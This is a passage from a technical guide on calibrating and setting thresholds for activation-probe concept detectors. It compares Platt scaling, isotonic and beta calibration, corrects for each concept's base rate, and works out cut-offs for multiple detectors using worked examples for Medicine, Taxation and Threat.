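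An operator can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on the raw scores and using the isotonic values only to report probabilities. The operator can then use the same calibration texts to set the threshold and to fit the isotonic function, because the threshold doesn't depend on that function.

### Data needs and behaviour in the tail

Platt scaling estimates two numbers from all the texts at once, while isotonic regression has to estimate each part of the curve from texts with similar scores. With 100 positives and 100 negatives for Taxation, the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression gives the fitted slope a standard error of about 0.5 around its true value of 3. At a score of 2.33, where the true probability is 92%, Platt scaling would give between 81% and 97% in about 95% of samples. Isotonic regression would have few texts to use there, since only about 17 of the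 200 score within 0.25 of 2.33. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the range for Platt scaling narrows to between 90% and 94%.

| | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Log-odds are a straight line in the score | Probability never falls as the score rises |
| What it estimates | Two numbers | A value for each block, with the number of blocks depending on the data |
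| Main risk | The wrong shape, which more data won't fix | Following noise in small samples |
| Above the highest-scoring negative | Keeps rising but never reaches 1 | Constant at 1 |
| Effect on ranking | None, if the slope is positive | Ties within blocks |

Neither method is reliable for the highest scores. For a Taxation score of 5, Platt scaling gives odds of about 36,000 to 1. That number comes entirely from extrapolating the fitted line, because 200 texts are too few to distinguish odds of 1,000 to 1 from odds of 36,000 to 1. Isotonic regression gives a probability of 1 only because no negative text in the calibration sample scored that high. This matters most for rare concepts, where most alarms worth reading have scores in this range.

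### Measuring calibration

The simplest check is a reliability diagram. The operator takes new labelled texts, groups them by predicted probability and plots the share of positives in each group against the average predicted probability. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, and points below it mean the predicted probabilities are too high. The diagram should also show how many texts each group contains, since a point based on only five texts is unreliable.

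The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ texts, with average stated probability $\bar p_k$ and share of positives $\bar y_k$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_k - \bar y_k \rvert$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the label $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

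Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, note that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule and ECE is not. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Log-loss is also proper, so both it and the Brier score reward a detector for separating positives from negatives as well as for being calibrated.

A detector that always outputs the base rate has an ECE of 0, so it can score better on ECE than a useful detector. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, give an example in which a language model's answers are right half the time. Assigning 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one gives an ECE of 0.25, although it separates them perfectly. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, a large comparison of classifiers by Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), a model that always predicted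 the overall share of positives had the best average rank on a related measure of calibration error.

Rare concepts make this worse, because ECE weights each group by its size. Suppose a badly calibrated Threat detector returns only two values on a stream of 100,000 texts with 100 threats:

| Stated probability | Texts | Threats | Share that are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
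| 0.0008 | 99,800 | 80 | 0.08% |

When this detector outputs a probability of 90%, it is right 10% of the time. But only 200 texts, 0.2% of the stream, get this score, so they add $0.002 \times 0.8 = 0.0016$ to the ECE, and the other group adds almost nothing. The total is far below the conventional limit of 0.05. Using ten groups of equal size doesn't help, as the top group then mixes the 200 texts with 9,800 low-scoring ones and the ECE is still 0.0016.

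The Brier score of 0.0023 also looks excellent, but it is worse than the 0.0010 the operator would get by assigning every text the base rate of 0.1%. The operator should therefore compare each Brier score with this baseline, which is $\pi(1-\pi)$ for a base rate $\pi$. It also helps to report the gap between stated probability and observed frequency for high-scoring texts alone, which is 80 percentage points here.

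Small test sets inflate ECE. For example, a perfectly calibrated detector whose outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance alone if it were tested on 100 texts split into ten groups of about ten. Published values are also hard to compare because the definitions differ. Miao and colleagues use 25 groups and consider only the probability of the model's top-ranked answer, whereas Mishra and colleagues use ten groups.

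### Temperature scaling, beta calibration and evidence from other classifiers

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one constant, so it is Platt scaling with $b$ fixed at zero. It can correct a logistic probe that is over-confident by a constant factor, but it can't change the score at which the probability is 0.5. It therefore wouldn't work on Threat's raw scores, where that score has to move from 0 to 3.25. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found temperature scaling generally ineffective for language models' confidence in code revisions. In the same study, replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

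Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, takes a probability $q$ between 0 and 1 and has three parameters:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a \log q - b \log(1-q) + c$$

If $a$ equals $b$, this is Platt scaling on the log-odds of $q$. Unequal values stretch the two ends of the scale by different amounts, which helps if a detector is over-confident about positives but not about negatives.

Kull and colleagues compared the methods on 41 datasets and seven types of classifier. Beta calibration had significantly better log-loss than Platt scaling for four types, including logistic regression. Part of the reason is that they applied Platt's sigmoid to outputs that were already probabilities. No choice of $a$ and $b$ then leaves a well-calibrated output unchanged, so the method can make a good classifier worse. If the input is log-odds instead, setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ leaves the output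 unchanged. For a logistic probe, it is therefore better to fit Platt scaling to $w \cdot z + b$, the score before the probe's own sigmoid. Beta calibration with its own parameters constrained to $a = b$ is equivalent to Platt scaling on log-odds, and the full version did as well or better in every comparison.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on many kinds of classifier and found that isotonic regression overfits more when data are scarce. Consistent with this, Kull and colleagues found that isotonic regression ranked better in log-loss on larger datasets for all seven types of classifier, though the trend was very weak for some.

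Calibration can also make good probabilities worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug tested five calibration methods on 21 classifiers for tabular data. Platt scaling lowered log-loss by 9.75% on average but helped in only about half the cases. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% but slightly raised log-loss. This is to be expected, because isotonic regression can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and log-loss penalizes these much more than the Brier score does when they are wrong. Beta calibration lowered log-loss by 13.7% and helped in 67% of cases.

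Some of the harm in that study may have come from holding out calibration data, which left less for training the classifiers, rather than from the fitted functions. AUROC fell slightly on average even with Platt scaling, which can't change AUROC when the slope is positive. Holding out data does little harm to probes for common concepts, but for a concept with 60 labelled positives it could matter more than the choice of calibration method.

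### Tests on activation probes

Few studies have calibrated classifiers that read activations, and most of those classifiers predict whether a language model's answer is correct rather than whether a text contains a concept. Mishra and colleagues compared raw scores, Platt scaling and isotonic regression for their probes of wrong medical answers. For each language model and style of writing, they split 200 held-out texts into 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. The raw scores' average ECE of 0.341 is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 test texts. But 100 test texts are too few to distinguish well between two methods that both work, and isotonic regression is at a disadvantage with only 100 calibration texts. Mishra and colleagues also describe Platt scaling as having one parameter, whereas the standard version has two.

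In a larger test, Subramani and colleagues trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on activations to predict whether a language model's output was correct. One task was calling software tools, with 800 examples for training, 200 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The table shows the error for five of their language models, using the best layer from the last third of each model. The error is smooth ECE, which replaces the groups in ECE with a moving average.

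| Language model | No calibration | Platt | Isotonic | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.084 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.026 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.076 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.078 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Phi-4 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.031 |

Every method reduced the error for every model. The average error was 0.067 without calibration, 0.030 with Platt scaling, 0.036 with isotonic regression and 0.029 with beta calibration. Platt scaling beat isotonic regression on four of the five models, though most of the differences are small enough to be noise.

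When Subramani and colleagues instead calibrated the language models' own confidence in their answers on the same task, isotonic regression had the lower error on four of the five models, with the largest gap on Phi-4 (0.008 versus 0.049). This is likely because that confidence is a product of many token probabilities and doesn't follow a sigmoid. The better method depends on the shape of the scores, so a result for one kind of score may not apply to another.

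Calibration hardly helped on a second task, writing one-sentence summaries of scientific papers. For the same five models, the average error was 0.090 without calibration and about 0.084 with each of the three methods. Only Gemma 3 4B improved much. A simple method that returned the share of correct outputs seen in training for each level of confidence was also off by 0.07 to 0.10. This suggests that the share of acceptable summaries probably differed between the training and test data, which no function fitted to the training data can correct.

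Platt scaling can do harm when applied to a different kind of text from the one it was fitted to. In *Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search*, an older student project, Tao, McCann and Calero Forero calibrated a probe that learns to tell true from false statements without labels. On film reviews, Platt scaling lowered its Brier score from 0.107 to 0.089. But when they fitted Platt scaling to yes/no reading questions and applied it to film reviews, the Brier score rose from 0.113 to 0.192 and accuracy fell from 87% to 72%.

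Isotonic regression did badly in that project even on the data it was meant for, with a Brier score of 0.155 and an accuracy of 72%. It can follow any rising curve, although Tao and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it has trouble with sigmoid shapes. Another possible explanation is that training a probe without labels doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". If the scale came out reversed for some of the 13 prompts, Platt scaling could correct this with a negative slope, whereas isotonic regression could only return a nearly constant value. Concept detectors trained on labels shouldn't have this problem.

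No published study appears to compare Platt scaling and isotonic regression concept by concept on a bank of activation probes. Until one does, Platt scaling on the log-odds is the more sensible default, because most concepts in a bank will have only tens or hundreds of labelled positives. For a concept with thousands, the operator can fit both methods and keep the one with the lower log-loss on held-out texts.

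## Correcting for each concept's base rate and choosing a probability cut-off

Platt scaling fitted to a half-positive calibration set gives probabilities for a stream in which half the texts contain the concept. In the running example, the real shares are 20%, 1% and 0.1%, so the fitted probability of 92% at each detector's 1% FPR threshold is too high for all three concepts. Correcting it takes one addition per concept, but the operator needs each concept's base rate, which is hard to measure for rare concepts.

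### Shifting the log-odds

Let $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ be the share of positives in the calibration set and $\pi$ the base rate in the stream. In logarithms, the odds form of Bayes' rule is a sum of one term for the score and one for the base rate:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{f_+(s)}{f_-(s)} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{cal}}}{1-\pi_{\text{cal}}}$$

Here $f_+(s)$ and $f_-(s)$ are the densities of score $s$ among positives and negatives. The corrected probability $p'$ obeys the same equation with $\pi$ in place of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Subtracting one from the other removes the densities:

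$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{cal}}}{1-\pi_{\text{cal}}}$$

The last term is zero when the calibration set is balanced. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the same rule for probabilities instead of log-odds.

| Concept | Log-odds of the base rate | Corrected log-odds | Probability at the 1% FPR threshold |
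|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −1.39 | 3s − 5.89 | 75% |
| Taxation | −4.60 | 3s − 9.10 | 11% |
| Threat | −6.91 | 2s − 13.41 | 1.2% |

At the threshold, the balanced odds are about 12 to 1 for every detector. Multiplying them by each concept's base-rate odds gives odds of 12 × 1/4 = 3 for Medicine, 12/99 for Taxation and 12/999 for Threat.

The correction changes only the constant in the Platt formula, so each detector's ranking and its threshold for a fixed FPR stay the same. The share $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is measured on the calibration set, not the probe's training set, because Platt scaling has already adjusted for the training mix. If the calibration set is a random sample of the stream, the two base-rate terms cancel, and adding the base rate anyway counts it twice.

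The derivation assumes that positives have the same score distribution in the calibration set as in the stream, and that negatives do too. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, point out that this holds if people chose the labelled examples only by their labels. Operators often choose them in other ways. In the earlier Taxation example, near misses make up half of the calibration negatives but only 2% of the negatives in the stream. At a score of 2.33, even a perfect fit to the calibration set gives a corrected probability of 2%, when the true probability is 9%. No change to the base rate can correct the probabilities at every score.

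The correction also can't repair a wrong slope. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes that correcting only the constant is not enough when a classifier's probabilities are already miscalibrated, so the operator should fit Platt scaling first and then shift the result. In a simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), the best possible classifier for the original data was miscalibrated on data with a new class mix, and the correction made it almost perfectly calibrated.

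### Why 11% at the threshold fits with 43% precision

A Taxation text that scores exactly 2.33 has an 11% chance of being about tax, yet 43% of the detector's alarms at that threshold are correct. The 11% applies to the weakest alarm the detector can raise, and precision averages over all the alarms, most of which score higher. In 100,000 texts they divide as follows:

| Taxation score | About tax | Not about tax | Share about tax |
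|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 to 3 | 250 | 856 | 23% |
| 3 to 3.5 | 191 | 111 | 63% |
| Above 3.5 | 309 | 23 | 93% |
| All alarms | 750 | 990 | 43% |

If the probabilities are calibrated, their average over all alarms equals the precision. A cut-off of 43% would therefore give a precision much higher than 43%, so an operator who wants 43% precision needs a lower cut-off. For someone reading alarms one at a time, the probability of each alarm is more useful than the average.

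### Estimating a rare base rate by reading texts

The most direct way to estimate a concept's base rate is to label a random sample of the stream. The estimate's relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of positives found, so rare concepts need large samples. With 2,000 texts, the operator would find about 20 on taxation, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6% to 1.5%. With 10,000 texts and ten threats, the interval would run from 0.05% to 0.18%. If a sample of $n$ texts contains no positives, the operator can conclude only that the base rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

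The detector can make the reading more efficient. The operator divides the stream into bands by score, samples each band separately and gives each labelled text a weight equal to the number of stream texts it represents. If band $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ texts, and the operator labels $n_h$ of them and finds $k_h$ positives, the estimate is

$$\hat\pi = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N} \cdot \frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

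The next table shows a typical result for Threat, with 1,000 labels in each of three bands.

| Threat score | Texts in the stream | Labelled | Threats found | Weight | Estimated threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.49 | 1,074 | 1,000 | 70 | 1.07 | 75 |
| 2.5 to 4.49 | 14,873 | 1,000 | 2 | 14.9 | 30 |
| Below 2.5 | 84,053 | 1,000 | 0 | 84.1 | 0 |

The estimate is 105 threats in 100,000 texts, or 0.105%. Without the weights it would be 72 out of 3,000, or 2.4%, which is 24 times the true rate. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.023 percentage points, compared with 0.058 for 3,000 random texts. A random sample would need almost 20,000 texts to match that precision.

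This gain depends on the detector being as good as the operator thinks. Finding a single threat in the sample from the lowest band would have added 84 to the estimate and nearly doubled it. Even with none found among 1,000 texts, that band could still contain up to about 250 threats, at 95% confidence. If the detector misses a kind of threat, such as polite ones, they fall in the band the operator samples most thinly, so it is worth putting a good share of the labels there.

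The same labels can also be used to fit Platt scaling if each text's loss is multiplied by its weight. Saerens and colleagues describe this weighting as the usual solution in survey statistics when the sampling depends on more than the label. The weighted sample then represents the stream, so no further base-rate correction is needed.

### Estimating it from unlabelled texts

Two methods use only the detector's output on the stream. The older one starts from the share of texts on which the detector fires, $a = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$, and solves for the base rate:

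$$\hat\pi = \frac{a - f}{r - f}$$

For Threat at a threshold of 4.49, the detector fires on 1.074% of texts, and the formula gives (1.074 − 1)/(75 − 1) = 0.1%, which is the correct base rate. But the operator knows the FPR only approximately. If the operator assumes an FPR of 1%, the estimate is 0.37% when the true FPR is 1.2%, and negative when it is 0.9%. The estimate is this sensitive because threats account for only 0.075 percentage points of the alarm rate, less than the usual error in a measured FPR.

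Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting models with unobserved labels. For one concept it works as follows:

1. Start with the calibration set's base rate.
2. Correct every unlabelled text's probability to the current base rate.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the base rate stops changing.

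On a large stream in the Taxation example, the estimates fall from 50% to 10.7%, 3.7%, 2.0% and 1.4%, and settle at 1%. The result is the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) prove in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this likelihood is concave, so the algorithm can't stop at a local maximum below the global one.

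Alexandari and colleagues also show that EM's performance depends heavily on calibration. On several image datasets, EM outperformed two newer methods built on the alarm-rate idea, but only after a calibration step that fits a constant as well as a slope, which for two classes is Platt scaling. Temperature scaling, which has no constant, left systematic errors in the average probability. They also recommend starting EM from the average fitted probability on the calibration set rather than the share of positive labels, because otherwise EM estimates a change in the base rate even when there is none. With Platt scaling, the two starting values are almost equal.

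Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data, using neural networks trained on balanced classes. When the true share was 20%, EM estimated 21.4% and the alarm-rate method 24.2%. When it was 10%, they estimated 14.7% and 18.1%. Both methods' estimates were too close to the 50% share in the training data, and the error grew when the networks had fewer training examples. An error of almost five points is tolerable for Medicine, but it would make the estimate for Taxation about six times too high.

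Correcting the outputs still improved classification. On a diabetes dataset where the positive share fell from 50% in training to 20% in testing, correction with EM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%. Using the true share would have raised it to 78.3%. In a companion paper, Latinne and colleagues (2001) report a gain of 5.8% from correcting the outputs of a logistic regression that labelled satellite maps.

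For rare concepts, the main danger is a small group of negatives that score like positives. Suppose 1% of Threat's negatives are film quotations with the same score distribution as real threats, and the calibration set contains none of them. EM can't distinguish these quotations from threats, so it converges to 1.1%, which is 11 times the true base rate of 0.1%. More unlabelled texts wouldn't reduce this bias, which is much larger than the sampling error. With perfect calibration, 100,000 unlabelled texts would give a standard error of only 0.02 percentage points.

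Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose a method that needs a weaker form of calibration than EM and report that it beats EM on two datasets of small images. The new method counts each example under its most probable label. Most threats in the running example have a corrected probability below 50%, so the method would probably miss them and underestimate the base rate.

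Operators should therefore rely on labelled audits for concepts like Threat and Taxation. They can use EM for common concepts, or as an easy check for whether a base rate has shifted. Saerens and colleagues give a likelihood-ratio test for detecting such a shift. They recommend correcting only when the test finds a significant change, since an unnecessary correction slightly reduced accuracy in their experiments.

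### How errors in the base rate affect the probabilities

If the estimated base rate of a rare concept is twice the true rate, the odds for every text roughly double. A text with a true probability of 50% then gets 67%, and one at 99% gets 99.5%. At Taxation's 1% FPR threshold, the stated probability would be 20% instead of 11%, or 6% if the estimate were half the true rate.

The audit found ten threats in 10,000 texts, which leaves the base rate uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. A threat alarm with a stated probability of 50% could therefore have a true probability anywhere from about 32% to 65%. This error affects how threat alarms rank against alarms for other concepts, but not their order among themselves. If the base rate estimate for Threat is too low, a reviewer who reads the most probable alarms first will get to the threat alarms too late.

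### A cut-off from the costs of mistakes

Once the probabilities are right, the costs of the two kinds of mistake determine the cut-off. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. If a text contains the concept with probability $p$, firing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Firing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

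With equal costs the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1%.

Elkan warns that people often measure costs from different starting points. In a well-known dataset on bank loans, the published costs include a loss for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. The same mistake is easy to make with alarms, because reviewing a correct alarm takes time too. If every review costs $v$ and a missed positive costs $m$, the detector should fire when $p > v/m$. If a review takes five minutes and a missed threat is judged as bad as losing 500 minutes of work, the threshold is 1%. The first formula gives the same answer if $c_{FN}$ is the cost of missing a positive minus the cost of catching it.

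The operator could instead retrain the probe on a different mix of positives and negatives so that a 50% cut-off gives the desired decisions. Elkan derives the right mix but argues that changing the mix has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. He recommends moving the cut-off and leaving the training data unchanged. If the probe ranks texts well but its probabilities are unreliable, the operator can choose the raw-score threshold with the lowest measured cost per text, $\pi(1-r)\,c_{FN} + (1-\pi)f\,c_{FP}$.

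### When one cut-off suits every concept

The following table shows what happens in the running example if all three concepts share a cut-off of 50% on the corrected probabilities.

| Concept | Raw threshold | FPR | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.96 | 2.5% | 85% | 17,007 | 1,991 | 90% |
| Taxation | 3.03 | 0.12% | 49% | 487 | 120 | 80% |
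| Threat | 6.70 | 0.007% | 21% | 21 | 7 | 75% |

This is the right policy if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad for every concept. With it, the bank makes about 5,700 mistakes in 100,000 texts, compared with about 8,100 when each detector has an FPR of 1%. But it misses 79 of the 100 threats, and most operators would probably consider a missed threat worse than a false alarm.

A single cut-off is right if the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm is the same for every concept. Where it differs, the operator can apply the cost formula to each concept. For example, if a missed threat is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for Threat falls to 1%, which gives an FPR of 1.2% and a recall of 77%.

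A fixed FPR also implies how much weight a miss gets relative to a false alarm, which the operator can calculate from the corrected probability at the threshold. At an FPR of 1%, that probability is 75% for Medicine, so a miss counts a third as much as a false alarm. For Taxation a miss counts 8 times as much, and for Threat 84 times. These weights look reasonable only because the rarest concept in the example is also the most serious. A harmless concept as rare as Threat, with an equally good detector, would get the same weight of 84.

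The two policies also respond differently to changes in the base rate. Suppose taxation texts rise from 1% to 5% of the stream when tax returns are due. A 50% cut-off on updated probabilities lowers the raw threshold from 3.03 to 2.48, because a given score is now better evidence of a tax text. The FPR rises from 0.12% to 0.66%, and false alarms from 120 to about 620 per 100,000 texts. The 50% cut-off minimises the number of mistakes, but the higher FPR breaks any promise to users about how often the detector flags harmless texts. With a fixed 1% FPR, false alarms would hardly change.

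A threshold set by a fixed FPR is also better supported by data. An operator can certify a 1% FPR with 299 independent negatives. The 50% cut-off for Threat, however, is 3.8 standard deviations above the negatives' mean, and only 7 of 99,900 negatives score that high, so it depends on the sigmoid having the right shape there. A sensible compromise is to use a fixed FPR to decide when each detector fires and the corrected probabilities to decide which alarms to read first.

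The justification for a shared cut-off does not apply to uncorrected scores. *A Unified View of Multi-Label Performance Measures* (Wu and Zhou, 2017) recommends a separate threshold for each label when classifiers rank texts correctly only within each label. Separately trained concept probes are classifiers of this kind until calibration and base-rate correction put their scores on a common scale.

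### Youden's index, precision targets and F1

Operators who don't want to state costs often choose a threshold by another rule. Each cell in the next table gives the corrected probability at the threshold, then the FPR, then recall.

| Rule | Medicine | Taxation | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 1% | 75% / 1% / 75% | 11% / 1% / 75% | 1.2% / 1% / 75% |
| Equal costs | 50% / 2.5% / 85% | 50% / 0.12% / 49% | 50% / 0.007% / 21% |
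| Youden's index | 20% / 6.7% / 93% | 1% / 6.7% / 93% | 0.1% / 6.7% / 93% |
| Precision of 50% | 2% / 25% / 99% | 15% / 0.7% / 71% | 23% / 0.035% / 35% |
| Maximum F1 | 44% / 3.0% / 87% | 32% / 0.28% / 59% | 21% / 0.04% / 36% |

For these detectors, Youden's index (recall minus FPR) is highest at the score that is equally common among positives and negatives. At that score the corrected probability equals the base rate, so the detector fires whenever a text is more likely than average to contain the concept. Using this cut-off amounts to counting a miss as 4 times as bad as a false alarm for Medicine, 99 times for Taxation and 999 times for Threat. It can be set without estimating the base rate, but only 1.4% of the resulting Threat alarms are correct.

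A precision target suits operators whose reviewers stop trusting a detector that is wrong too often. But precision is averaged over all alarms, so alarms that are very likely correct can offset ones that are almost certainly wrong. The Medicine detector has so many correct alarms that it can fire on a quarter of all negatives and still reach 50% precision. At that threshold, it fires on texts with a 2% chance of being about medicine. Adding a minimum probability for each alarm prevents this.

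F1 combines recall and precision without stated weights for misses and false alarms. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for calibrated probabilities, the cut-off with the highest F1 is half of that highest F1. F1 equals $2\,TP$ divided by the sum of the number of positives and the number of alarms. Firing on one more text that has probability $p$ of being positive adds $2p$ to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. That raises the fraction only if $2p$ is greater than the current $F_1$, so the detector should fire on every text with $p > F_1/2$ and on no others. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this cut-off is never above 50%. In the running example, the highest F1 scores are 0.87 for Medicine, 0.63 for Taxation and 0.41 for Threat, which give the cut-offs of 44%, 32% and 21% in the table.

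The rule oddly gives weaker detectors lower cut-offs, because the cut-off falls as the best F1 falls. The weaker Taxation detector, whose positives follow Normal(1, 1), has a best F1 of only 0.09, so its cut-off is below 5%. It then raises about 1,860 false alarms for 140 correct detections, while the better detector raises about 270 false alarms for 590 correct detections. With a cut-off of 50%, the weaker detector would almost never fire, which is reasonable because its probabilities are almost never that high.

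Among the biomedical terms that Lipton and colleagues studied, the best F1 for "Humans" was 0.92, with a cut-off of 0.46. For "Platypus", the best F1 was 0.0005, so the cut-off was 0.0002, which explains why the system assigned that term so freely. Because the best F1 depends on the whole batch, the decision on one text can also change with the other texts in the batch. In their example, a text with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if that is the highest probability in its batch, but not if all the others have a probability of 0.5, because the cut-off is then about a third.

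The cut-offs also depend on how F1 is averaged. Maximizing macro-F1 gives each concept its own probability cut-off, equal to half that concept's best F1. By the same argument, maximizing micro-F1, which pools the counts, gives one cut-off for the whole bank, and this is in effect set by the most common concept. In the running example it is 43%, almost the same as the cut-off for Medicine, the most common concept, and it catches only 24% of threats, the rarest.

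### F1 and fixed-FPR thresholds on image generators

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared F1 thresholds with fixed-FPR thresholds in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*. They measured how often three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion produce each of 64 concepts, including protected characters, identifiable people and unsafe content. Their detector used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, rather than an activation probe, and had a separate threshold for each concept.

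By default, each threshold maximised F1 on labelled development images. The alternative thresholds were set to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on the same images. Xu and colleagues checked whether the choice affected one of their main findings, that the generators produce a concept more often from a learned embedding (a vector trained to represent the concept) than from an ordinary text prompt. For one generator with standard prompts, the difference in frequency was 0.25 with F1 thresholds and 0.24 with 5% FPR thresholds. The difference stayed at 0.22 in a second setting and 0.23 in a third.

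The finding therefore didn't depend on the threshold rule, but this is weak evidence that the rule doesn't matter for a monitor. The finding compares averages over many concepts, so errors for single concepts can cancel out. The comparison doesn't measure each concept's recall or FPR on new images. Each threshold also rested on only 42 images (2,688 development images for 64 concepts), fewer than the 59 negatives needed to certify an FPR of 5%. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to the frequencies this detector reports.

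Xu and colleagues' calibration results are more relevant to a shared cut-off. They fitted one isotonic and one Platt function for text prompts and another pair for embeddings, pooling all concepts. On held-out images, both methods reduced ECE in all six settings, and isotonic regression reduced it more. In one setting, ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.081 with isotonic regression and to 0.107 with Platt scaling. Replacing raw scores with isotonic probabilities in that setting changed up to 17% of decisions, with the largest effect at a cut-off of 0.60, but they don't report how many of those changes were improvements. A pooled function also gives the same probability to equal scores for two concepts, even if one concept is far rarer than the other, so a low pooled ECE doesn't show that the probabilities are right for each concept.

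## Setting thresholds for many detectors and for concepts in a hierarchy

A false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% is modest for one detector, but running many detectors on each text makes a false alarm more likely. If the detectors err independently, 23 of them at 1% each raise at least one false alarm on 21% of the texts that contain none of the concepts, and 100 do so on 63%. Some concepts also include others, as Finance includes Taxation. With separate thresholds, the Taxation detector can fire on a text when the Finance detector does not, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

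### Dividing a false-alarm budget

The 21% and 63% come from the same compounding formula as for conversations, $1-(1-p)^n$, with $n$ now the number of detectors. The formula assumes that detectors err independently, which is unlikely when they read the same activations. For 23 detectors that each err on 1% of texts, the share of texts with at least one error could be anywhere from 1%, if all the detectors err on the same texts, to 23%, if no two err on the same text.

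The operator can use the upper bound to limit the total by choosing a false-alarm rate $F$ for the whole bank and giving each detector a share $f_c$, so that the shares add up to $F$. The bank's false-alarm rate then can't exceed $F$, however the detectors' errors are related. The table shows the drawbacks of splitting a total of 1% equally. The third column is the smallest number of negatives that can certify each detector's share with 95% confidence, and the last is the Taxation detector's recall when its FPR equals that share.

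| Detectors | FPR for each | Negatives needed | Taxation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.33% | 898 | 61% |
| 23 | 0.043% | 6,889 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 24% |

Each detector in a bank of 100 therefore needs about 30,000 negatives. The detectors can share one collection of 30,000 texts if it contains none of the 100 concepts. But each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so several of the 100 may well be wrong. To be 95% confident that all of them hold, the operator needs about 76,000 texts.

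The shares can be unequal. With three detectors and a total of 1%, an operator who cares most about threats could give Threat 0.8% and the other two 0.1% each. Recall for Threat then rises from 61% to 72%, while recall for Medicine and Taxation falls to 46%. In 100,000 texts, the bank catches 11 more threats and misses about 3,000 more medical texts and 150 more tax texts.

There is also a best split for any given set of priorities. Let $w_c$ be the value of catching one positive of concept $c$, $\pi_c$ its base rate and $r_c$ its recall. The operator wants to maximise $\sum_c w_c \pi_c r_c$ while keeping $\sum_c f_c = F$. At the best split, moving a little of the budget from one detector to another gains nothing, so

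$$w_c\,\pi_c\,\frac{dr_c}{df_c} = \lambda \quad \text{for every concept } c$$

where $\lambda$ is the same number for all concepts. The slope $dr_c/df_c$ is the likelihood ratio of a score at the threshold. For a rare concept, $\pi_c$ times this ratio is roughly the odds that a text at the threshold is a positive, so the rule says that these odds times $w_c$ should be equal across the bank. Medicine, Taxation and Threat have equally good detectors, which means that an equal split is best only if $w_c$ is inversely proportional to the base rate. An operator who splits the budget equally is in effect valuing one threat as much as 10 tax texts or 200 medical texts.

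### One threshold on the bank's joint output

The operator can instead calibrate the bank as if it were a single detector:

1. On one set of negatives, measure the mean and standard deviation of each detector's scores.
2. On a second set, standardise the scores and keep only the highest one for each text.
3. Set one threshold on these highest scores, in the same way as for a single detector.

Certifying a 1% total then takes only 299 texts in the second set, compared with 30,000 for 100 separate certificates. Each concept still has its own raw threshold, because the shared value corresponds to a different raw score for each detector.

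This method also allows a lower threshold when detectors err together. If 100 detectors with bell-curve scores err independently, the joint threshold is about 3.72 standard deviations, the same as with an equal split. If they instead form ten groups of ten, and the detectors in each group always err on the same texts, the threshold falls to 3.09 and the taxation detector's recall rises from 24% to 46%.

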